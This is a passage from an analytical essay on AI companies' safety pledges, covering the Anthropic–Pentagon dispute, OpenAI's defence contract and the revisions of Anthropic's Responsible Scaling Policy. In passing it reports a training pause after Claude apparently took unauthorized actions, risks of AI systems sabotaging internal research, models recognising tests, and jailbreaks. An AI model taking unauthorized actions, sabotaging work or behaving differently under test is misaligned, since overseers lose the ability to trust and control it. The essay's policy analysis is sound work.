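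By 2024 the two pledges with time limits had held up better than the one without, although it is less certain whether they still stand in late 2026. The scope terms "general purpose", "police" and "criminal investigations" gave the companies the most leeway. Three cases are too few to conclude much about time limits in general, and the companies probably gave up little business by keeping these pledges. Amazon had few publicly known police customers, and IBM was leaving a market in which it was not a leader.

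### The White House commitments of 2023

An "until" clause appeared again in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

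The text states only an intention, so a company that withdrew early could say its intention had changed. It is also unclear when the commitments end, because the text does not specify which jurisdiction's regulations count. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Each overlaps with parts of the list, but neither covers all of it. Few laws would, since one of the eight commitments is to use AI to help with "society's greatest challenges". A company could argue today that its commitments have lapsed, and a critic could argue that they still apply, because the text supports both readings.

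The commitments contain a second temporal hedge, in the definition of the models they cover. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, they cover practically every leading model released since. If the frontier moves with the industry, a model that only matches a rival's is exempt. The text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the frontier, which favours the fixed date.

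The government that had collected the promises left office in January 2025. Within weeks, Anthropic removed a passage about them from its website. After the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out, Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would make the connection clearer. The episode suggests the pledge still had some influence on the company, at least when someone was watching, though researchers who scored all the signatories found very uneven compliance.

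### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's usage policy applied to governments too, but by June 2024 the company had written exceptions for some government agencies. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes these exceptions as "carefully calibrated" for "carefully selected" agencies. They allowed these agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. The other restrictions, including those on the design or use of weapons, stayed in force, according to the fuller extract in an online forum post, *Claude goes to War?* (2024).

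The current policy's exception clause for government customers is not limited to intelligence work. ConductAtlas' compliance guide *Anthropic Usage Policy* notes that the published prohibitions may therefore not apply to these customers, and that Anthropic has no public mechanism for disclosing which exceptions it has granted.

Anthropic seems to have gone well beyond the 2024 exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts a federal appeals court's finding that the company had loosened its terms for national-security use but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the military was reportedly using Claude in March 2026, through a system run by the contractor Palantir, to propose targets in its campaign in Iran. Proposing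 targets for a military campaign is helping to use weapons on any ordinary reading, so Anthropic either relaxed its weapons rule for this customer or read the rule narrowly, and someone who followed only the public policy could not have told which.

### Which of Anthropic's objections would expire

The dispute began in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent a memo telling his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by the 27th. Amodei refused on the 26th.

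The reliability objection to fully autonomous weapons would no longer apply if models improved enough, but Amodei didn't say how reliable they would have to be. Outsiders therefore have no agreed standard for judging whether the objection still applies. The Department could claim that a new model was good enough while Anthropic kept asking for greater reliability.

Amodei also argued that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". This reason, too, depends on present conditions, but better models alone would not remove it. Someone would have to build the guardrails, which would presumably include rules about who supervises a weapon and who answers for its errors. The weapons refusal would therefore not necessarily end as soon as the models are accurate.

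Progress in AI would instead strengthen Amodei's objection in principle to mass domestic surveillance. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei worried that powerful AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A more capable model would do this better. Amodei did tie one part of his argument to the present, writing that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up". A ban by Congress would make Anthropic's contractual ban largely redundant. If Congress expressly authorised the surveillance, Anthropic could no longer argue that the law had not caught up, but it could still argue that the practice was incompatible with democratic values.

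The weapons refusal was also narrower than it might sound. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

### The government's response and the court cases

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It also reports President Trump's accusation that Anthropic was trying to "strong-arm" the government. If the Pentagon's statement was sincere, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do with Claude than about who should decide. But a statement of intention gives a supplier little assurance, and the government can revise it more easily than a contract.

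On 27 February Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. The same day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A formal determination followed on 3 March, and on 6 March the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the label affected only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department.

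The Department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts have disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported the decision. As Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explained, the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but it may not punish Anthropic for its refusal by telling contractors to cut unrelated business with the company.
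- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Department "had ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. The dissent turned on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the Department has been moving its work elsewhere. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and nine days later *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off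 Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the migration as nearly finished.

Anthropic has kept to its refusal under much greater pressure than the facial recognition pledges faced. In court the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and months later it was still fighting the designation and had not accepted the Department's terms. This is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it wrote, but it doesn't show that the refusal restrained the military, which has since signed agreements with eight other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks.

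### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI, which had deleted its ban on military use two years earlier, signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. It announced three "red lines" that ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It also asked the government to offer other companies the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

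The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the red lines. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this sentence prohibits nothing if none of them requires it. On surveillance, the original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required compliance with the Constitution and a list of existing laws. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* objects that the government regards some domestic mass surveillance as legal.

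OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal had been "rushed". After protests from users and from employees of OpenAI and Google, OpenAI published an amendment on 2 March. Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Department "understands" this to cover deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

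The amendment addresses Amodei's example of purchased records, and on this point it goes further than the law at the time. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, sees two weaknesses. The prohibition opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so its meaning may depend on how the government reads those laws. The word "intentionally" may also leave out of the prohibition any information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task.

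Outsiders also can't compare the published words with the signed ones. On 3 March, sources told Axios that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The government later released the classified-network contract with heavy redactions. A government lawyer confirmed a version with the phrase "minimal refusal rates" as the executed contract before the government disowned that version, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the final contract doesn't contain it. In the released contract, the section with the same heading as the one containing the phrase is entirely blacked out.

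### Whether the contract fixes the law of 2026

OpenAI says its contract holds the Department to the laws "as they exist today". If so, the contract contains the opposite of a temporal hedge, because today's legal limits would still apply if the laws changed. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national-security partnerships, was asked on X whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use. She replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing.

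Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that the wording published on 28 February does not lock in the law as it stood at signing. Courts ordinarily judge a use by the law in force when it happens. Parties who want the law of an earlier date to govern can add a "freezing clause", which the published text lacks. These clauses, found mainly in international investment agreements, would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing.

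They also cite Supreme Court cases, which seem to me to carry less of the argument than the drafting does.

In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), the Court refused to enforce a railroad's promise of free lifetime passes to a couple because Congress had since banned free passes. The law had become stricter in that case, whereas OpenAI worries that it will become looser. If it does, the Department could legally keep honouring the older, stricter limit, much as any buyer can accept limits on how it uses a product. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which Howard and Versweyveld also cite, the Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with savings banks when Congress changed the rules. A clear promise to bear the risk of legal change can thus entitle the other party to compensation, even though it can't stop Congress from legislating.

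The published wording is the larger problem for OpenAI. The weapons clause depends on what "Department policy requires", and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that the Department can rewrite its own policy. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names and don't specify which version applies, and Congress has amended both laws many times.

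OpenAI's strongest argument rests on the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by its date, 25 January 2023. Howard and Versweyveld read the contract's sentence about the directive as only describing it. A court might instead decide that the sentence imposes a duty, since it states that any use of AI in such systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". Even then, the sentence would preserve a requirement to test the weapons, not to keep them under human control. A system that passed the tests would satisfy that requirement, so this protection, like Amodei's point about reliability, would weaken as models improve.

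OpenAI has also relied on technical limits. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. These limits could stop a forbidden use before it happened, whereas OpenAI could terminate the contract only afterwards. They also do not depend on the law as it stood on a particular date. But Tillipman asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's filters blocked something that "all lawful purposes" allows, and the published contract language does not settle this. Hegseth's January memo called for models free from such constraints, which suggests the Department would want "all lawful purposes" to prevail.

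## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version by version

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy restricts Anthropic itself, whereas the pledges in the Pentagon dispute restrict what a customer may do with a model. The policy once included a potentially very costly promise to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards for them were not ready. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Nine months later, it announced pauses that it described as voluntary.

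### How the first version worked

The policy required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

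The policy required Anthropic to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, or sooner if a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, so three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient make a ninefold increase. A model that passed was supposed to be at least a sixfold increase short of the danger point. If a model came too close and the next safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

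Anthropic wanted its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it wanted rivals to adopt similar policies. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had expected the highest levels of safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to reach, and had hoped governments would be helping by then. Its promise to pause unilaterally therefore rested on a hope that it would not be acting alone when it needed those safeguards. The policy did not generally make the promise conditional on others acting too, but a footnote let the company loosen its safeguards in some cases if a rival advanced without them.

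### The nine versions

The change log at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version. The table sorts the main changes by how they affect Anthropic's duties. Anthropic does not sort them this way and often describes a change as a clarification.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified, or direction unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | First version | | |
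| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research; adds written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months, not three; the autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint; the sixfold margin goes | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards and no longer also a class of models |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; Anthropic must reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Splits the AI-research threshold in two |
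| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | | ASL-3 security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Drops the pause; turns the strictest safeguards into recommendations; removes the lower AI-research threshold | Separates the company's plans from advice to the industry |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | | Settles the AI-research threshold on the reading that is harder to meet | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
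| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may demand outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | | |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | | | Revises the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and the rules on reports about single models |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a Risk Report | Full reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff; narrows the AI-research threshold again | Several outside reviewers may divide a report between them |

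Version 3.4 is the latest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page in November was the August risk report.

The log inside the policy is a better guide to what a version changed than the summaries on Anthropic's website. The web summary of version 2.1 describes "minor updates" and lists three additions, but it leaves out the promise that Anthropic dropped. The log includes the removal and the reason for it.

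### Version 2.0 and the shortfalls

Version 2.0, the first rewrite, kept the promise to pause but changed many of the conditions that would trigger it. Version 1.0 had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running. Reaching that threshold automatically triggered a requirement for stricter safeguards. Under 2.0, reaching the same point only prompted further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3. That may be right, but replacing an automatic trigger with a checkpoint lets the company decide when to act, so outsiders can no longer tell in advance when it must.

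Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is stricter in one way, since a dangerous model could pass a badly chosen test. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because they have to judge how strong the case is instead of just seeing whether the model passed a named test.

The same month, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls in the policy's first year, including the late evaluations and the missing safety margin. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it thought better, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first. For three of the four shortfalls, its remedy included rewording the policy to match what it had done. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed to be more flexible.

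Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months. Its reasons had some merit. It had used the three extra days to get better test results, and it argued that testing every three months pushed teams to test often instead of well. But a short grace period would have been enough to solve a three-day problem.

### The insider amendment of May 2025

ASL-3 includes a security standard meant to stop outsiders and some insiders from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", in effect employees under the control of a very capable government. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May.

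Anthropic argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. It expected the risks from automated AI research to come from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a thief could publish the weights and give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

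The timing fits two explanations. While preparing to activate the standard, Anthropic may have realised that one of its requirements made little sense, or that it couldn't meet that requirement. If its defences did not cover those insiders on 22 May, then without the amendment it would have had to delay a model or break its own rule. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is true, so they have good reason to give less credit for compliance when the rule changed a week earlier.

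### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. The table compares it with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The quotations in the right-hand column come from version 3.4.

| Subject | Until 24 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models unless safeguards "will keep risks below acceptable levels" | No general duty. Outside a few cases that depend on rivals, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
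| Security against state-backed thieves | A standard Anthropic set for itself, under the name ASL-4 | A recommendation to the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| AI that does AI research | A first threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher, above which Anthropic owed an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of progress. A "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation |
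| Plans for better safeguards | Required levels, the higher ones still unwritten | Roadmap goals, which are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |

Some commitments remain firm, including one to keep ASL-3 protections or better ones for models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, whatever Anthropic's rivals do. But GovAI points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet one of them. Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks it covers, without explaining why.

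On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the entry-level AI-research threshold. It conceded that ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". Fourteen days later, Anthropic removed the threshold. To its credit, it had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6, and so did much of what the old rule would have required.

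### Anthropic's reasons

The central reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If the careful developers stop while the others continue, the least careful set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

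Anthropic also found that thresholds were much vaguer in practice than on paper. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing such tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but saying that it may have crossed one persuades few people. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

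This is a fair description of the evidence, but it does little to justify dropping the pause. Anthropic had been applying the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which shows that a company can follow a precautionary rule under uncertainty.

Another argument is that if the required safeguards are out of reach, a promise to pause until they are ready is a promise to stop indefinitely. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". But the next step in Anthropic's policy corresponded roughly to SL4, one level lower. The finding is therefore evidence that the promise would probably have become impossible to keep at some point, but not strong evidence that it already was.

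GovAI also reports the argument that when crossing a threshold triggers very burdensome safeguards or a halt, the company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed, which may falsely reassure the public. The same argument applies to any burdensome promise if whoever made it also judges whether its condition has been met. A company can reduce the problem by making the promise less burdensome or by letting someone else judge. Anthropic adopted the second approach only in part.

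Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to resent it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

### What GovAI and Mowshowitz made of it

GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because it changed the promise to pause. The old promise had given Anthropic more reason not to release a badly protected model, since doing so would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Admitting high risk in a report and then defending the release would not have the same effect.

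GovAI became more positive after closer study. It thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, falling behind its rivals, or kept it and used the footnote to get out of it, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. The third option was to drop the promise openly and publish more. GovAI preferred this, and had thought Anthropic unlikely to pause anyway.

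GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have added less demanding unconditional duties, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above some level of capability. It also worries that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reporting, and that Anthropic will mostly be evaluating its own work. It argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation.

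Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators (outside testers working inside the company) on its own, but would slow down only if the industry did too. He thought the company was understating both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. His reading closely fits the reasoning of version 3.0. A month later, Anthropic slowed down on its own, at least a little.

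### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

After February 2026, Anthropic revised the AI-research threshold twice more. The wording of version 3.0 could have meant that AI had doubled either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress, which is harder to double because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily yield twice the results. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means it grows about 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years.

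Under version 3.4, overall progress must also be accelerating. A company would not meet the threshold if AI tools doubled its pace of research but other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic reasons that the existing trend might then continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better ones. This makes sense for predicting the speed of progress, but such a company would rely just as heavily on AI systems to do research and have just as much reason to worry about what they were doing unsupervised.

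On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on any current model. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

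Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of this kind would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to pause if they were not ready. The pause might not have started yet, since the determination depends on future models. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must carry out its own listed plans, which include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development so that AI can search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and Risk Reports with outside review. According to the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

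The episode somewhat supports the argument about incentives. Declaring the threshold crossed had become less burdensome, and Anthropic declared it early, based on a forecast. But it did so in a document for investors, and a company selling shares has legal reasons, unrelated to its safety policy, to disclose such things.

### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and the riskier ones it uses only internally. It must also explain in each report why it believes the benefits justify the risks. This goes further than the old policy, and GovAI knew of no other leading company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) in eight claims, then lists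 limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on AI research in November, with access to the unredacted version. It also published a broader assessment, in which it said Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. As Zinner points out, readers therefore lack the evidence to judge the forecasts behind the announcement of 10 November.

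METR also thought that the public version understated how much progress had sped up. Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. Anthropic had last changed the threshold's wording on 8 July, a week earlier. The figure was so close to the threshold that the wording could determine whether Anthropic had crossed it.

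These reviews are the best result of version 3.0. They partly answer GovAI's complaint about self-assessment, because METR saw material that the public could not and published its disagreement. But they were largely voluntary. The policy requires outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold. No reviewer can make Anthropic stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

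### The Roadmap so far

The Roadmap's goals are soft, but Anthropic has reported meeting several. In April 2026 it announced that it had launched its "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them.

Anthropic pays members of the public who find ways past its safeguards. A harder goal was to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all of them together by 1 January 2027. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system, compared it with the public programmes it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October. The measure of success was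 Anthropic's own report, but the goal is easier to check than many firmer-sounding promises because Anthropic published the deadline and the standard of comparison in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October version of the Roadmap added a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027.

A good record on the Roadmap doesn't make up for the lost promise, because launching a project or writing a report is a much smaller step than halting a project. But it does suggest that a company may still act on a softly worded goal when the goal is specific and within its power.

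### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had interrupted its work once before November. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and put pretraining researchers on safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

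On 30 November Amodei announced more, in an essay that also proposed legislation to slow AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". News reports tended to run three measures together:

- Anthropic put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said it could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".
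- It had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The first and second quotations are from *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Models already on sale stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. It would try out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted the law to require.

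Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. He wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He still opposed a general halt to AI development, which he considered both infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic can evidently still pause, even though version 3.0 dropped its duty to do so. This counts against the simplest worry about that version, which is that Anthropic would never hold a model back without the promise. When Anthropic described how the old policy had worked, it mentioned no pause. It credited the promise with making it build the ASL-3 safeguards in time, and getting safeguards built may be a more useful effect of such a promise than causing a pause.

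The release pause follows the old policy's logic, since Anthropic held the models back after finding that its filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". But the published rule is gone. The old policy required Anthropic to set out the ASL-3 standard in advance, and anyone who learned that it had resumed too early could have called this a breach. Now Anthropic sets the standard, judges when it has met it, and can resume on any date without breaking a promise.

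The pauses have also cost Anthropic fairly little so far. It had raised $81 billion in its share sale eleven days earlier and had released a new model that month. Its shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei called the delays to releases and internal use "costly", and putting off a launch surely loses some revenue. But the old promise mattered most if the safeguards would take a year or more and a rival was about to overtake Anthropic. A six-week pause taken from a strong position is weak evidence of what the company would do in that situation.

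The pauses are in some tension with Anthropic's reasons for dropping the duty to pause. In February, Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because others would set the pace. In November it stopped alone for a short time, partly in the hope that the others would follow. The two positions are consistent if the February argument is only about long pauses, but then it justified removing an open-ended duty to pause, not a time-limited one. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to withhold for up to three months any new model whose filters failed a published test, and its conduct in November suggests that it could have kept that promise.

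## Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic dropped its duty to pause mainly because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful ones. AI developers had been adding competitor clauses to their safety frameworks since 2023 to address this worry. The earliest covered emergencies, while some current ones affect ordinary decisions about releasing a model.

### The triggers and duties

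METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its first RSP. A week after that policy took effect, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) offered sample wording to other developers. The table compares that wording with Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses and with a passage in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Text | Trigger | What the company may or must do | Conditions and limits |
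|---|---|---|---|
| METR, model wording, September 2023 | Rivals' scaling (building ever more capable models) is unacceptably dangerous, and the company has exhausted other ways of preventing the risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation | May keep scaling in some scenarios | Tells its staff, board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe" |
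| Anthropic, RSP 1.0, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is likely and imminent, where AI would help in the defence | Could loosen its restrictions substantially | Consults governments and publishes its case as far as possible |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.0, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Might lower its required safeguards | Acknowledges the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invests significantly in pressing the US government to regulate |
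| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Could adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | Judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise; acknowledges the change publicly; stays more protective than the rival and shares information to show it |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.0, February 2026: in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
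| RSP 3.0: careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | Applies "as far as we can tell" |
| RSP 3.0: a better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | Need not delay anything |
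| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | May count this towards finding the risk of its own release acceptable | The passage attaches none |

METR's wording would be the most embarrassing to use, because a company would have to tell the authorities that its own work was dangerous. That embarrassment is useful in an escape clause, because few executives would make such a statement for a small commercial advantage, but one who believed the argument for continuing still could.

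In its first policy, Anthropic set a trigger that ordinary competition was very unlikely to meet. It also would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing danger when it judged how dangerous a model was, since the fact that theirs pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Thirteen months later, Anthropic partly reversed this position. Under version 2.0, a commercial rival with poor safeguards could be enough to meet the trigger, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

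Marginal risk is the risk a company's model adds beyond what rivals' models already create. Under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic used marginal risk only to decide how strong its safeguards had to be. To decide whether a model was dangerous at all, it still compared the help the model gave an attacker with what the attacker could have found online in 2023. Anthropic could therefore have lowered its safeguards because of a rival, but it would have had to admit that its own model had crossed the threshold.

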